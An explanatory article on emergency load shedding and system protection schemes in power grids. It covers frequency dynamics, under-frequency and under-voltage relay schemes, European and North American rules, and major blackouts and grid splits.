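# Emergency load shedding and system protection schemes as least-harm fallbacks on power grids

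## Why doing nothing is not safe on a power grid

Load shedding is the deliberate disconnection of some electricity customers to keep the rest of a power grid running. ("Load" means the demand for electricity, or the customers and equipment that draw it.) Grid companies shed load when too little generation remains to serve everyone, or when the surviving lines cannot carry the power. They also install special protection schemes, which detect a specified event or condition and automatically take a planned action, such as disconnecting customers, shutting down generators or splitting the network. Engineers adopt these measures, despite the harm they do, because the alternative may be a blackout of the whole system within seconds.

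A power grid that has just lost a tenth of its generation will probably collapse if its operators change nothing. Many other machines have a safe state, such as a train braked to a halt or a factory robot with the power to its motors cut, but a grid in this condition does not. Anyone designing a controller for it, whether a simple automatic switch or an AI system, therefore has to choose a fallback (the action the controller takes when normal control cannot keep the system within limits) from options that all harm someone.

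### Supply, demand and frequency

Power stations and large wind and solar farms feed the transmission network, the high-voltage lines that carry electricity over long distances. Substations lower the voltage and pass the power to distribution networks. Each line in a distribution network, called a feeder, serves a group of customers. The feeder is usually the smallest unit that load shedding can switch off, so a clinic and the shop next door may well lose power together. Small generators such as rooftop solar panels also connect to distribution networks.

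Power lines store almost no energy, so generators or batteries must supply electricity at the same instant customers use it. Any shortfall is taken from the kinetic energy of the spinning generators, which slows them down.

Most grids run on alternating current, with a frequency of 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. In a conventional power station, a turbine turns a heavy rotor, and its speed sets the frequency. All such rotors on one interconnected network turn in step, so the frequency is practically the same from Portugal to Poland. When demand exceeds generation, the load brakes the rotors harder than the turbines drive them, so they slow down and the frequency falls across the whole network at once.

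Inertia makes that fall gradual. As the rotors slow they give up kinetic energy, which covers the shortfall for a moment. Engineers describe the amount available by the inertia constant H, the kinetic energy stored at normal speed divided by the system's rated power. The result is a time. With H = 4 seconds, the rotors hold as much energy as the whole system delivers in four seconds at full output. The swing equation, simplified to treat the grid as one large machine, then gives the rate at which frequency changes:

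df/dt = −ΔP · f₀ / (2H)

Here f is the frequency in hertz, t is time in seconds and f₀ is the nominal frequency. ΔP is the deficit (demand minus generation) as a fraction of rated power. The 2 appears because kinetic energy varies with the square of speed, so a 1% drop in speed releases about 2% of the stored energy.

### A collapse in a few seconds

If a fully loaded 50 Hz grid with an inertia constant (H) of 4 s loses 10% of its generation and has no reserves, its frequency starts to fall at 0.10 × 50 / 8 = 0.625 Hz per second. At that rate it passes 49 Hz after 1.6 seconds and 47.5 Hz after 4 seconds.

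ENTSO-E's *System Defence Plan* (2022), a study by the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, treats a grid frequency below 47.5 Hz as a blackout. Generators that meet current European rules stay connected down to that frequency. Below it, they may disconnect to protect their equipment, because long steam-turbine blades can vibrate destructively when they turn at speeds other than the one they were designed for, and the pumps and fans that keep a power station running also slow down.

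Demand corrects part of the deficit without intervention, because many motors draw less power as they turn more slowly. In ENTSO-E's model, total demand falls by about 2% for each hertz the frequency drops, so closing a 10% gap this way would take a drop of 5 Hz, to 45 Hz. Including this effect in the swing equation slows the fall only a little, with the frequency reaching 49 Hz after about 1.8 seconds and 47.5 Hz after about 5.5 seconds. At that point half of the deficit remains and generators begin to disconnect. Each disconnection makes the deficit larger, so the grid never reaches the balance at 45 Hz.

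Some generators disconnect well before the frequency falls to 47.5 Hz. ENTSO-E surveyed grid operators in Continental Europe and found about 19 GW of older or non-compliant capacity set to disconnect between 49.8 and 49.0 Hz, and another 45 GW at 48.0 Hz. Not all of this capacity runs at once, but peak demand in the study's 2022 scenario was 435 GW, so these disconnections could still remove a noticeable share of the supply.

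The example also assumes fairly high inertia. Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect through power electronics, and by default they add little or no inertia. The time constants in ENTSO-E's scenarios correspond to an H of about 3.3 s at peak load in 2022, and about 1.6 s in an hour of very high wind and solar output in 2030. In that hour, a 10% deficit would make the frequency start falling at 1.6 Hz per second and drop below 49 Hz in little more than half a second. According to ENTSO-E, existing protection can manage a fall of at most 1 Hz per second.

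No control-room operator can read an alarm, work out its cause and choose whom to disconnect in that time, so somebody has to make the choice beforehand and build it into equipment.

A deficit of 10% is an extreme case on a large grid, and operators do keep reserves. But ENTSO-E's *Requirements for Minimum Inertia in the Nordic Power System* (2025) shows that reserves must also act before the frequency falls too far. The Nordic operators measure inertia as stored energy, in gigawatt-seconds (GWs), and plan for the sudden loss of 1,450 MW, the output of Sweden's Oskarshamn 3 reactor. With 100 GWs in the rotors, which they consider very low, the swing equation gives an initial fall of about 0.36 Hz per second. At that rate, the frequency would drop from 50 Hz to 49 Hz in under three seconds. At the 2024 average of 194 GWs, the fall is a little over half as fast. In the operators' simulations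 of the 100 GWs case, roughly 300 MW of fast reserve kept the frequency above 49 Hz. Adding 600 MW of the ordinary disturbance reserve instead did not, because too much of it arrived after the frequency had reached its lowest point. The operators designed the ordinary reserve to be sufficient alone at 150 GWs or more, and the system spent 339 hours below that level in 2024, up from 88 in 2022.

### Voltage can fail separately

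Frequency measures the balance between supply and demand across the whole grid. Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current through equipment, varies from place to place, so it can collapse in one region while the frequency is still close to normal everywhere.

Voltage on the transmission network depends mostly on reactive power. This is energy that moves back and forth in every alternating-current cycle between the sources and the electric and magnetic fields of lines, transformers and motors, without doing lasting work. A local shortage of reactive power lowers the voltage, and a surplus raises it. Reactive power travels poorly over long distances, so operators need equipment near the shortage or surplus that can supply or absorb it.

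Heavily loaded lines consume reactive power, and the voltage at their far end sags. Transformers then automatically restore the customers' voltage, which also restores demand and puts more strain on the same lines. If the nearby generators are already at their limits, the voltage can collapse. ENTSO-E's *Technical Background and Recommendations for Defence Plans* (2010) lists voltage collapses in France in 1987, the Netherlands in 1997 and Poland in 2006.

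Voltage can also rise too high, because lightly loaded lines produce reactive power. If it rises far enough, generators disconnect to avoid damage, and losing generators that were absorbing reactive power raises the voltage further. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) attributes the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 to such a cascade, in which each disconnection causes the next, and calls it the first blackout of its kind in Europe. Such blackouts may not stay rare, since Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026 that another ENTSO-E panel had traced a blackout in North Macedonia to overvoltage.

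### How much failure a grid can absorb

Operators prepare for failures by running the grid so that it can lose any one important component, such as a line, a transformer or a large generator, and keep working. This is called the N-1 criterion because one of the grid's N components may fail. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), the EU's rulebook for running transmission grids, requires that after a contingency (a failure on a list that the operator must simulate), the remaining components can handle the new situation without breaking the limits on voltage, power flow and frequency.

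The rule is deliberately not designed to cover every combination of failures. Two or three failures at once, or a second failure before operators have adjusted to the first, can exceed what it covers. Trying to secure the grid against every combination would be enormously expensive and would still miss some. In Continental Europe, the reserves cover the loss of 3 GW of generation, while the 10% deficit in the worked example would be about 44 GW at peak load.

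The European Commission sorts a grid's condition into five states. In the normal state, everything is within limits and would remain so after any failure on a predefined list, once operators had taken their planned corrective actions. In the alert state, everything is still within limits and customers notice nothing, but at least one of three conditions holds. Either a listed failure would break the limits even after corrective actions, or the operator has lost more than 20% of its reserves for over half an hour and cannot replace them, or the frequency has stayed too far from 50 Hz for too long.

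The emergency state begins when the grid breaks a limit, when the operator loses essential control-room tools for more than 30 minutes, or when any measure in the defence plan operates. Automatic load shedding is one of these measures, so a grid that uses it is in an emergency by definition, even if the shedding works perfectly. The blackout state begins when an operator's area loses more than half its demand or has no voltage for at least three minutes. Restoration starts when the operator begins to carry out its restoration plan during an emergency or a blackout.

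A grid does not always pass through these states in order. ENTSO-E explained in 2010 that a disturbance on a densely meshed network usually passes through all of them, which leaves some time to measure and react. On a weak, heavily loaded network, a single failure can take the grid straight from normal operation to a blackout unless a defence plan intervenes.

### A partial cut and a full blackout

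On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line in Britain, and two large power stations and many small local generators dropped out together. The reserves were too small to cover the combined loss, which triggered the disconnections that followed, according to *Investigation into 9 August 2019 power outage* by Ofgem, the British energy regulator. Networks' *What can we learn from August 9th?* reports that automatic equipment had cut off 1.1 million customers within 80 seconds of the strike. The UK government's *GB power system* (2019) puts the disconnected demand at about 973 MW. The grid's frequency returned to normal within five minutes and all customers had power again within 45 minutes, but there was knock-on disruption to rail, health, water and oil services.

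Distribution companies could reconnect customers quickly because the surrounding grid had stayed energised. They only had to close switches once enough generation was available. After a full blackout there is no live grid, and most power stations cannot start without one because their pumps, fans and control systems need outside electricity. Restoration then depends on black start, in which a few stations that can start alone, typically hydroelectric plants or gas turbines with their own batteries or diesel generators, energise small parts of the network. Operators add customers and other power stations to these islands gradually, because each block of load they connect disturbs the frequency of a system with very little inertia. Finally, they synchronise neighbouring islands and join them.

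Restoring the grid takes hours, even when neighbours can help. The Iberian system failed at 12:33. Some of Spain's first attempts at a black start failed, but it had eight black-start islands running by 15:30, according to Power Peak Digest. Portugal's transmission system was fully restored at 00:22 the next day and Spain's at 04:00. The last customers waited about 17 hours for power, according to *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) by UKERC, a British energy research centre.

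These two events had different causes and vastly different scales, so the gap between 45 minutes and 17 hours does not measure what load shedding saved Britain in 2019. But the reason for the gap applies to power grids generally, because a partial cut keeps generators running, which makes a quick recovery possible. According to ENTSO-E, avoiding a total blackout is more or less a matter of keeping the generating units running.

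### The defences in order

When generation falls short, inertia and the natural drop in demand act first, without anyone's help. After that, European practice roughly follows this sequence:

1. **Reserves.** Generators and batteries raise their output automatically. They have to hold the frequency within 0.2 Hz of its nominal value, and slower reserves then bring it back to 50 Hz.
2. **Pumps and contracted customers.** Below 49.8 Hz, pumped-storage plants stop using electricity to push water uphill, and customers with interruptible supplies, often large factories, lose power under terms they have accepted.
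3. **Automatic load shedding.** Below 49 Hz, relays (devices that measure a quantity such as frequency and open a circuit breaker when a set condition is met) cut off blocks of ordinary customers, who have agreed to nothing.
4. **Separation.** Operators or automatic devices split the network, so that a part which can balance itself survives when another part fails.
5. **Generator self-protection.** Around 47.5 Hz generators disconnect to avoid damage. This saves the machines, which the restoration will need, at the cost of the supply.

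The list runs roughly from measures that nobody notices to a total blackout, and load shedding is the first measure that cuts off people who never volunteered. Separation may sometimes have to come before any load shedding, though, because groups of generators can fall out of step with one another while the frequency is still above 49 Hz.

ENTSO-E says that emergency plans can make a return to stability more likely but cannot guarantee it. It tested the European plan in a simulation with imbalances of up to 10% of total load. The frequency stayed between 47.5 and 51.5 Hz in all six main scenarios, but in the 2030 scenario with high wind and solar output it changed faster than existing protection can manage. ENTSO-E endorses the plan only for imbalances of up to about 5%. That limit also assumes that the European grid stays connected, because the simulation treats it as a single point and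 cannot represent overloaded lines, local voltage collapse or a split network. ENTSO-E expects a split to be a harder test, because the separate parts would have larger imbalances for their size, with less inertia and fewer reserves to handle them.

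## How automatic under-frequency load shedding works

Under-frequency load shedding (UFLS) is the automatic disconnection of blocks of customers when grid frequency falls below preset thresholds. European rules call it low frequency demand disconnection. Relays in substations measure the local frequency and open circuit breakers at these thresholds, without instructions from a control room or signals from one another. This works because the whole grid shares one frequency, so a relay in Lisbon can detect a shortage in Poland almost as well as one in Warsaw.

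### From the 1965 blackout to binding rules

Some utilities had under-frequency relays before 1965, but the practice spread after the Northeast blackout of 9 November that year. A relay at a hydroelectric station near Niagara Falls disconnected a heavily loaded line. Its power shifted to neighbouring lines and overloaded them, and the network broke into islands. About 30 million people in Ontario and the north-eastern United States lost power. Some of the islands, including the one around New York City, had too little generation for their demand, and nobody cut load fast enough to save them. The Federal Power Commission, which investigated the blackout, urged utilities to install automatic load shedding. In 1968 the utilities founded what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to coordinate their reliability rules.

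Common plans and enforceable rules came much later. In western North America, utilities first drew up a coordinated plan in the 1980s and formally adopted one in 1997, after three system-wide disturbances in 1996, according to the *2024-2026 Underfrequency Load Shedding Program Assessment* (2026) by the Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC), the region's reliability body. Reliability standards became mandatory in the United States in 2007. The federal energy regulator left load shedding out at first because the draft standard had blanks for regional procedures that nobody had submitted, according to *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding Requirements* by SERC, WECC's counterpart in the south-east. The regulator approved a complete version in 2012, 47 years after the blackout.

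### From measurement to open breaker

A UFLS relay measures frequency from the voltage waveform in its substation. One cycle lasts 20 milliseconds at 50 Hz and about 20.4 at 49 Hz, so the relay has to detect differences of a small fraction of a millisecond in a signal that faults and switching distort. To do this, it usually measures over several cycles. Modern relays are accurate to about 0.03 Hz, according to ENTSO-E's *Technical background for the Low Frequency Demand Disconnection requirements* (2014), the European grid operators' study of how to design their schemes.

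If the frequency stays below the threshold for a set time, the relay closes a contact, which sends current through an auxiliary circuit to the trip coil of a circuit breaker. The breaker opens, and every customer supplied through it loses power. ENTSO-E recommends that the whole sequence, including measurement and breaker operation, take no more than 150 ms and in no case more than 300 ms. The western North American plan allows 14 cycles at 60 Hz, or 233 ms.

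A relay with no delay could disconnect a town because of a brief distortion of the waveform, so SERC requires a delay setting of at least 0.1 seconds.

Planners assign feeders to frequency thresholds in advance, usually leaving out hospitals and other protected customers where they can. In most of Continental Europe in 2014, the relays were installed where the transmission network meets the distribution network, so each one could switch off a large area. ENTSO-E expected operators to need more relays at lower voltages as small generators spread, because disconnecting a feeder with many solar panels also removes generation.

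### Choosing the thresholds and the steps

The first threshold has to be low enough for reserves to act first. ENTSO-E set it at 49.0 Hz, which leaves one hertz for reserves and for measures such as switching off pumps. It set the last threshold at 48.0 Hz, half a hertz above the level at which generators may disconnect. The common plan includes no further steps below 48.0 Hz, though individual operators can still take extreme measures.

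According to *Critical Inertia of the Three U.S. Interconnections* (2026), NERC also uses the first UFLS threshold to define a grid's critical inertia. This is the least inertia that lets reserves stop the fall in frequency after the largest credible loss, before the first UFLS stage operates.

The total load in the scheme must cover the largest deficit that planners consider credible, plus a margin. The margin is needed because some relays will fail to operate, and some generators will disconnect as the frequency falls and enlarge the deficit.

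Dividing this total into many small steps makes it easier to match the deficit, but relay accuracy limits how closely the thresholds can be spaced. If two steps are 0.05 Hz apart and each relay can be off by 0.03 Hz, the steps may operate together or in the wrong order. ENTSO-E recommends a spacing of 0.1 to 0.2 Hz, which allows up to about ten steps between 49 and 48 Hz.

### A worked example

Suppose a 50 Hz grid sheds load in ten steps, each 5% of total load. The first step triggers at 49.0 Hz, the second at 48.9 Hz, and so on down to 48.1 Hz. Each step takes 150 ms to operate. The grid's inertia constant H is 4 s, and for simplicity it has no reserves and demand does not respond to frequency.

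If a 50 Hz grid loses generation equal to 20% of its load, the swing equation gives an initial frequency drop of 0.20 × 50 / 8 = 1.25 Hz per second. At that rate, frequency would reach 47.5 Hz in two seconds without load shedding.

| Time after the loss | Event | Remaining deficit | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 s | Frequency reaches the first threshold | 20% | 49.00 Hz |
| 0.95 s | First step disconnects | 15% | 48.81 Hz |
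| 1.03 s | Second step disconnects | 10% | 48.74 Hz |
| 1.11 s | Third step disconnects | 5% | 48.69 Hz |
| 1.24 s | Fourth step disconnects | 0% | 48.65 Hz |

Frequency passes the second threshold before the first step has disconnected any customers. But each step slows the fall, so the frequency stops just above the fifth threshold, at 48.6 Hz. The scheme has cut exactly the missing 20% in about 1.25 seconds.

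The grid has avoided collapse, but its frequency stays at 48.65 Hz because supply and demand now match. A real grid would use its remaining reserves or shed a little more load to raise the frequency. North American plans include extra blocks of load for this purpose, with higher thresholds and longer delays. SERC describes relays that wait a second or more and then cut load if the frequency stalls below 60 Hz, and the western plan sets aside 6% of load to shed if the frequency stalls.

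After a smaller loss, the scheme can shed too much load. With a 12% deficit, the first two steps leave 2% uncovered at about 48.83 Hz. The frequency then falls slowly to 48.8 Hz and triggers the third step, which brings the total cut to 15%, or 3 percentage points more than the deficit. The frequency stops falling at 48.78 Hz and climbs at about 0.19 Hz per second. If no generator reduced its output, the frequency would pass 50 Hz about 8.5 seconds after the original loss and keep rising.

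This result depends on the simplifications. If demand falls by 2% for each hertz, as in ENTSO-E's models, that response is just enough to cover the last 2%, and the third step never operates. Reserves would also help. Fixed steps can still overshoot because the relays detect only that the frequency has fallen below a threshold, not how much power is missing.

Delay makes the overshoot worse. If each step in the 20% deficit example takes 300 ms, the longest delay ENTSO-E allows, frequency drops to about 48.48 Hz before the fourth step disconnects, passing the fifth and sixth thresholds on the way. Those two steps then operate although the deficit is already gone, so the scheme cuts 30% of load to cover a 20% loss. Halving the inertia has the same effect as doubling the delay, because frequency falls twice as far while the breakers are opening. A scheme tuned for a high-inertia grid can therefore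 disconnect far too many people on a low-inertia grid, even if every relay works as specified.

### The danger of shedding too much

Cutting too much load harms more customers than necessary. It can also leave supply above demand, which raises the frequency. Generators have upper frequency limits as well as lower ones, and if many of them disconnect together, the grid is short of power again. In its simulations, ENTSO-E required the frequency to stay below 50.2 Hz as it recovered.

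Voltage also rises, because the lines that fed the disconnected customers are now lightly loaded and produce surplus reactive power, and some of the generators that could have absorbed it may already be offline. Engineers watch the ratio of voltage to frequency (V/Hz) because the magnetic cores of generators and transformers saturate and overheat if it is too high. After a large loss of generation, low frequency and high voltage can both raise this ratio at once.

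### ENTSO-E's simulations of 2014

ENTSO-E simulated 15 possible plans, along with the mix of settings operators then used, to decide how many load-shedding steps to use and how large to make them. The model treated Continental Europe as one large machine, with reserves, demand that responds to frequency, and wind and solar plants that disconnect at certain frequencies. The simulations covered high demand (440 GW) and low demand (220 GW), each with no renewable generation and with a large amount of it, and generation losses from 1% to 60% of load.

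ENTSO-E accepted a result if the frequency was between 49.9 and 50.1 Hz after 40 seconds and had never reached 50.2 Hz. It rated a result "critical" if the frequency finished outside that band but between 49.2 and 50.2 Hz, or if the rebound reached 50.2 Hz. A critical result is tolerable in an emergency but may call for further action. ENTSO-E rejected anything worse.

| Plan | Steps | Total load covered | Main result |
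|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Six, growing from 2% to 10% | 40% | Good for some large losses, never for small ones |
| 3 | Four of 12.5% | 50% | Frequency ends too high in every case at peak demand |
| 4 | Four, shrinking from 15% to 5% | 40% | Good only for the largest losses |
| 11 | Ten of 2% | 20% | Frequency never returns to 50 Hz |
| 8 | Eight of 5% | 40% | Among the best |
| 13 | Ten of 4% | 40% | Among the best |
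| 14 | Ten of 5% | 50% | Among the best |
| 15 | Ten of 6% | 60% | Frequency mostly ends too high |

Shedding load in equal steps worked best. Plan 1, which started with small cuts and made them larger if the frequency kept falling, handled losses below 10% badly, and those are the most likely. Its first step alone was too small to restore the frequency, and by the third step the cuts were large enough to make it overshoot. Starting with a large cut made the frequency overshoot immediately.

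Plan 14 has the same steps as the worked example. Its results were all acceptable without renewables but became critical with them. ENTSO-E found that plan 8 also became critical in most cases with renewables. So even the best plans were sensitive to generation that disconnects while frequency is falling.

The settings in use in 2014 were less orderly. They would have cut about 13% of load at 49.0 Hz and a total of 48% by 47.7 Hz, with very uneven amounts cut at each of 13 thresholds. They worked in the simulations, but the frequency ended too high after losses of up to 10% and did not recover far enough after losses of 30% to 40%.

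ENTSO-E recommended that each operator be able to shed 40% to 50% of a reference load, in six to ten steps of 5% to 10% each. Plan 13 performed well, although its 4% steps are just below the recommended size. ENTSO-E also recommended spreading the shedding evenly across and within countries, since cuts concentrated in one area would change line flows and could overload the lines.

Like ENTSO-E's 2022 model, this one had no lines or local voltages, so it could not test this last point. ENTSO-E defended the simplicity by arguing that detailed models depend on settings and grid conditions that nobody knows accurately for the moment of a disturbance, and can give even less consistent answers. That seems a fair reason to use the model for choosing step sizes, but it gives much less support to a claim that the chosen plan would save the grid.

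### The European split of November 2006

ENTSO-E checked its model against a real event. On the evening of 4 November 2006, a German operator switched off a double line across the river Ems to let a cruise ship pass. Other lines overloaded and disconnected, and the Continental European grid split into three parts. The western part, from Portugal to western Germany, had been importing power from the east, so the split left it 8.9 GW short of its 190 GW load, a deficit of nearly 5%.

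The frequency fell to about 49 Hz. As it fell, according to ENTSO-E, another 10.9 GW of generation disconnected because of the low frequency, more than the original shortfall. Both wind farms and conventional plants disconnected. The total shortfall came to nearly 20 GW, over 10% of the load.

Relays cut about 17 GW of customers' load, and pumped-storage plants stopped another 1.6 GW of pumping, according to the final report of UCTE, ENTSO-E's predecessor. Reserves and the natural fall in demand covered the rest of the shortfall. The western grid kept running, and operators rejoined the three parts in under 40 minutes. The frequency in ENTSO-E's simulation closely matched the recorded frequency.

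The event is good evidence that UFLS can work on a very large grid in circumstances nobody had rehearsed. It also shows how much of the harm generator settings can cause. If the 10.9 GW had stayed connected, the shortfall would have been less than half as large, and reserves might have covered a good part of it.

### The rules in Europe and North America

Most of the 2014 recommendations became law. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017), the EU's code for grid emergencies and restoration, required every transmission operator to design a defence plan by 18 December 2018. Its annex prescribes the design of the load-shedding scheme for each synchronous area (a region that shares one frequency). The consolidated text records one correction, from 2019. Britain copied the regulation into its own law when it left the EU.

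| | Continental Europe | Nordic | Great Britain | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mandatory level | 49.0 Hz | 48.7–48.8 Hz | 48.8 Hz | 48.85 Hz |
| Load to cut at that level | 5% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Final mandatory level | 48.0 Hz | 48.0 Hz | 48.0 Hz | 48.5 Hz |
| Total load to cut by then | 45% | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| Permitted deviation in load cut at a given frequency (percentage points) | ±7 | ±10 | ±10 | ±7 |
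| Minimum number of steps | 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Largest single step | 10% | 15% | 10% | 12% |

The percentages refer to total national load. Ireland's scheme covers the most load within the narrowest frequency band. This makes sense on a small island grid, where one power station or undersea cable can supply a large share of demand and the frequency falls quickly if that supply is lost. The first step in Continental Europe is now 5%, well below the 13% that the old settings would have cut at 49.0 Hz.

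North American rules set the result that load shedding must achieve and leave regional planners to design the steps. NERC's standard PRC-006, *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*, requires a scheme that can handle a deficit of up to 25% of load. The current version, PRC-006-5, took effect on 1 April 2021. Planners first identify the islands into which their grid might split and then simulate the deficit in each one, which is a stricter starting point than assuming the grid stays whole.

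In the simulation, frequency must stay above 58.0 Hz for the first two seconds. This lower limit then rises gradually, and within a minute the frequency must settle between 59.3 and 60.7 Hz. An upper limit on the rebound starts at 61.8 Hz and falls in a similar way. The standard also limits the ratio of voltage to frequency (V/Hz) at larger generators, which may exceed 1.18 times normal for no more than two seconds in total and 1.10 times normal for no more than 45 seconds. A plan that stops the frequency from falling by cutting far too much load would therefore fail.

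Planners must repeat the assessment at least every five years. If a real island forms and its frequency falls far enough to trigger UFLS, they must review how the scheme performed within a year. If they find a flaw, they must reassess the design within two years of the event.

Europe's 45% is the share of load that relays must be ready to cut, while North America's 25% is the deficit that the grid must withstand. To meet the North American requirement, utilities have to fit relays to somewhat more than 25% of load. SERC requires at least 30% of peak demand, in three or more steps. The main western plan covers 31.1% in five steps from 59.1 to 58.3 Hz, with another 6% in case the frequency stalls.

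Prescribed steps are easy to inspect, and they keep dozens of national operators consistent with one another. But the European annex does not require an operator to show that its own island would survive. The American rule requires this to be shown by simulation, which may be inaccurate.

### How the western plan passed its test

In simulations for the 2019, 2021 and 2023 assessments, the western plan failed to stop frequency from dropping below 58 Hz somewhere in the region at a 25% deficit, according to WECC's *UFLS PRC-006-5 D.B.3.1 Corrective Action Plan* (2025). WECC planned to start by improving its models and simulation methods. If that did not work, utilities would have to fit more relays, and as a last resort WECC would raise the amount of load that the plan covers. In July 2025, the simulated frequency was still dipping too low, according to Anderst's *Underfrequency Load Shedding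 Work Group Update* (2025) to WECC's reliability committee.

By January 2026 the plan met the frequency limits in all 12 simulations, which covered two islands, heavy and light demand, and deficits of 10%, 20% and 25%. Engineers had corrected many errors in the models and, in several cases, staggered the loss of generation instead of removing it all at once. WECC argued that so many power stations would never disconnect at the same instant across such a large area. This is reasonable, but the engineers adjusted the delays by trial and error until a simulation succeeded. Staggering also makes the test easier, because relays can shed the first blocks of load before the rest of the deficit arrives.

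WECC closed the corrective plan in February 2026 without requiring more relays. It will now allow generator trips in such tests to be up to two seconds apart, as long as the frequency still falls to the lowest thresholds, according to *Under Frequency Load Shedding Work Group Update* (Anderst, 2026).

Two problems remain in the northern island. Utilities there had relays on only about 27% of load in the heavy-demand case and 25% in the light one, excluding the blocks for frequency stalling, against a design figure of roughly 30%. The 25% generation deficit used about two thirds of the load available for shedding, which left some margin. V/Hz also exceeded its limits at a few generators in five of the northern simulations, because the loss of so much load and generation raised the voltage. WECC suspects that incomplete models explain some of this. In the southern island, for example, only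 10 of 1,964 switchable voltage-control devices had a model that could respond during a simulation.

The western version of PRC-006 had also lacked the national rule that planners must draw up a corrective plan after a failed assessment. In April 2026, WECC's members voted on adding the rule, and WECC's *Unofficial Comment Form* (2026) invited comments until 4 June on its start date.

### Adaptive schemes

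Since fixed steps respond only to how low the frequency has fallen, engineers have long looked for ways to estimate the deficit itself and cut the right amount at once. Such schemes are called adaptive. The usual method runs the swing equation backwards, from the rate of change of frequency (RoCoF) to the missing power:

ΔP = (2H / f₀) × |df/dt|

In the worked example, a relay that measured 1.25 Hz per second and had the right value of H would calculate 2 × 4 / 50 × 1.25 = 0.20, and could cut 20% of load in a single action without waiting for 49.0 Hz. It would also avoid cutting 15% of load for a 12% deficit. *Modeling and Verification of Advanced Under-Frequency Load Shedding Schemes* (Zhang, 2016) simulated three advanced schemes and found that all of them could stop the fall in frequency. Their performance depended heavily on how demand responds to changes in the grid, which a relay cannot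 easily measure.

The estimate also requires an accurate value for inertia, which changes through the day as power stations start and stop. If H has fallen to 3 s but the relay is still set for 4 s, a 15% loss makes frequency fall at 1.25 Hz per second, the same rate as a 20% loss at 4 s, so the relay cuts 20%.

Measuring the rate is harder still, because any noise in the frequency measurement becomes much larger noise in its rate of change. A short circuit or the switching of a transformer can briefly look like a catastrophic loss of generation. Averaging over a longer time reduces the noise but uses up the time the method was meant to save. *Theoretical and Experimental Limitations of RoCoF Estimation* (Gutiérrez-Florensa, Sanniti and colleagues, 2025) reports that practical schemes often average over 500 to 1,000 ms, and that the standards body IEEE relaxed the permitted error for one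 class of grid sensor from 0.01 to 0.4 Hz per second. In the worked example, an error of 0.4 Hz per second would shift the estimated deficit by 6.4% of total load, more than a whole step.

Just after a disturbance, the voltage waveform may be so distorted that it does not repeat from one cycle to the next, and frequency then has no clear meaning. Gutiérrez-Florensa and colleagues propose a method that detects these moments and excludes them from the average. They tested it on recordings from Italy, where the grid operator Terna had energised a transformer during a restoration test. The conventional estimate of the rate of change of frequency passed 1 Hz per second, high enough to be mistaken for a serious emergency. The new estimate stayed within normal limits, even with the averaging time cut from 500 to 250 ms.

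They then simulated a loss of 2.44 GW on a standard test grid with low inertia. Relays cut 20% of load when the rate passed one threshold and another 20% when it passed a second. With conventional measurement, the estimated rate at some locations never reached the thresholds, so those relays shed too little. The new method shed more load, sooner, and the frequency did not fall as far. But the test is little help in judging the risk of cutting too much, because the two blocks together came to 2.43 GW, almost equal to the loss. The simulation also left out ordinary frequency thresholds, which a real scheme would probably keep as a backup.

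The time saved is modest. In the worked example, a 500 ms average followed by the 200 ms delay used in that simulation would lead to a decision about 0.7 seconds after the loss, compared with 0.95 seconds for the first fixed step. The new method would reduce this to a little under half a second. The gain would matter more on a grid with less inertia, where fixed steps overshoot most. ENTSO-E advised in 2014 that only operators who regularly import a lot of power should use rate-of-change triggers, because local faults can set them off.

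Other researchers keep the simple relays and use optimisation to choose better settings for them. *AC Dynamics-aware Trajectory Optimization with Binary Enforcement for Adaptive UFLS Design* (2025) describes an algorithm that picks the thresholds and locations before any emergency. On a small 60 Hz test network with a 25% deficit, the first stage cut 20% of every candidate load between 59.45 and 59.49 Hz. The second stage cut another 20% at three locations near 59.26 Hz, which stopped the fall in frequency before the third stage, which held the most critical loads, was needed. Existing relays can use such settings without new features. But the first-stage thresholds lie within 0.04 Hz of one another, which is about the smallest difference relays can distinguish, and the published settings come from a single case, so a different loss of generation might call for different ones.

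On small islands, operators can account for load shedding when they schedule power stations each day. *A Corrective Frequency-Constrained Unit Commitment with Data-driven Estimation of Optimal UFLS* (2025) uses a statistical estimate of how much load the grid would have to shed after each possible failure. The scheduler can then hold less reserve where shedding would cover the shortfall. Simulations covered every possible outage on a sample day in a Spanish island system with its existing fixed-step relays. Frequency fell below 48 Hz less often than under the standard schedule. Because shedding would replace some reserve, customers would bear part of a risk that generators now cover.

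## Voltage-triggered shedding and outages ordered by operators

To a first approximation, shedding the right amount of load anywhere on a grid relieves a shortage of generation. But low voltage is a local problem, so shedding load in the wrong city does almost nothing to relieve it.

### Why the place matters

Consider a city that gets all its power over two identical long lines from distant power stations. If the lines have no resistance and the city's equipment draws no reactive power, the most they can deliver is

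P_max = E² / (2X)

E is the voltage at the power stations, and X is the combined reactance of the lines (their opposition to alternating current). Beyond this limit, voltage in the city falls faster than current rises, so connecting more equipment reduces the power delivered. Losing one of the two lines doubles X and halves the limit.

Suppose the two lines can deliver at most 2,000 MW and the city draws 1,200 MW. The voltage in the city is then about 95% of the voltage at the power stations. If one line fails, the limit drops to 1,000 MW, and the city cannot draw 1,200 MW at any voltage. The power stations could still generate enough, so there is no generation shortage to trigger the under-frequency relays.

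Cutting 200 MW in the city would bring demand down to the limit but leave the voltage there at only 71%, too low for most equipment. Restoring it to 90% would take a cut of about 415 MW. The same cut beside the power stations would leave the remaining line as overloaded as before.

### How under-voltage load shedding works

Under-voltage load shedding (UVLS) disconnects customers, usually automatically, when the local voltage stays too low. Planners simulate the loss of lines and generators to find where voltage sinks, then test which substations would raise it most by cutting load. A typical North American scheme cuts several hundred megawatts in city centres, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). Once voltage has stayed below about 89% to 92% of normal for several seconds, relays cut one block of load, then another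 if the first does not stop the decline.

The voltage threshold for shedding has to be lower than any voltage the grid can recover from unaided, but high enough to leave time to act. It is harder to choose than a frequency threshold because capacitor banks, which supply reactive power, can hold the voltage close to normal until the grid is near its limit, and then the voltage falls steeply. The same setting may therefore give good warning one day and very little another.

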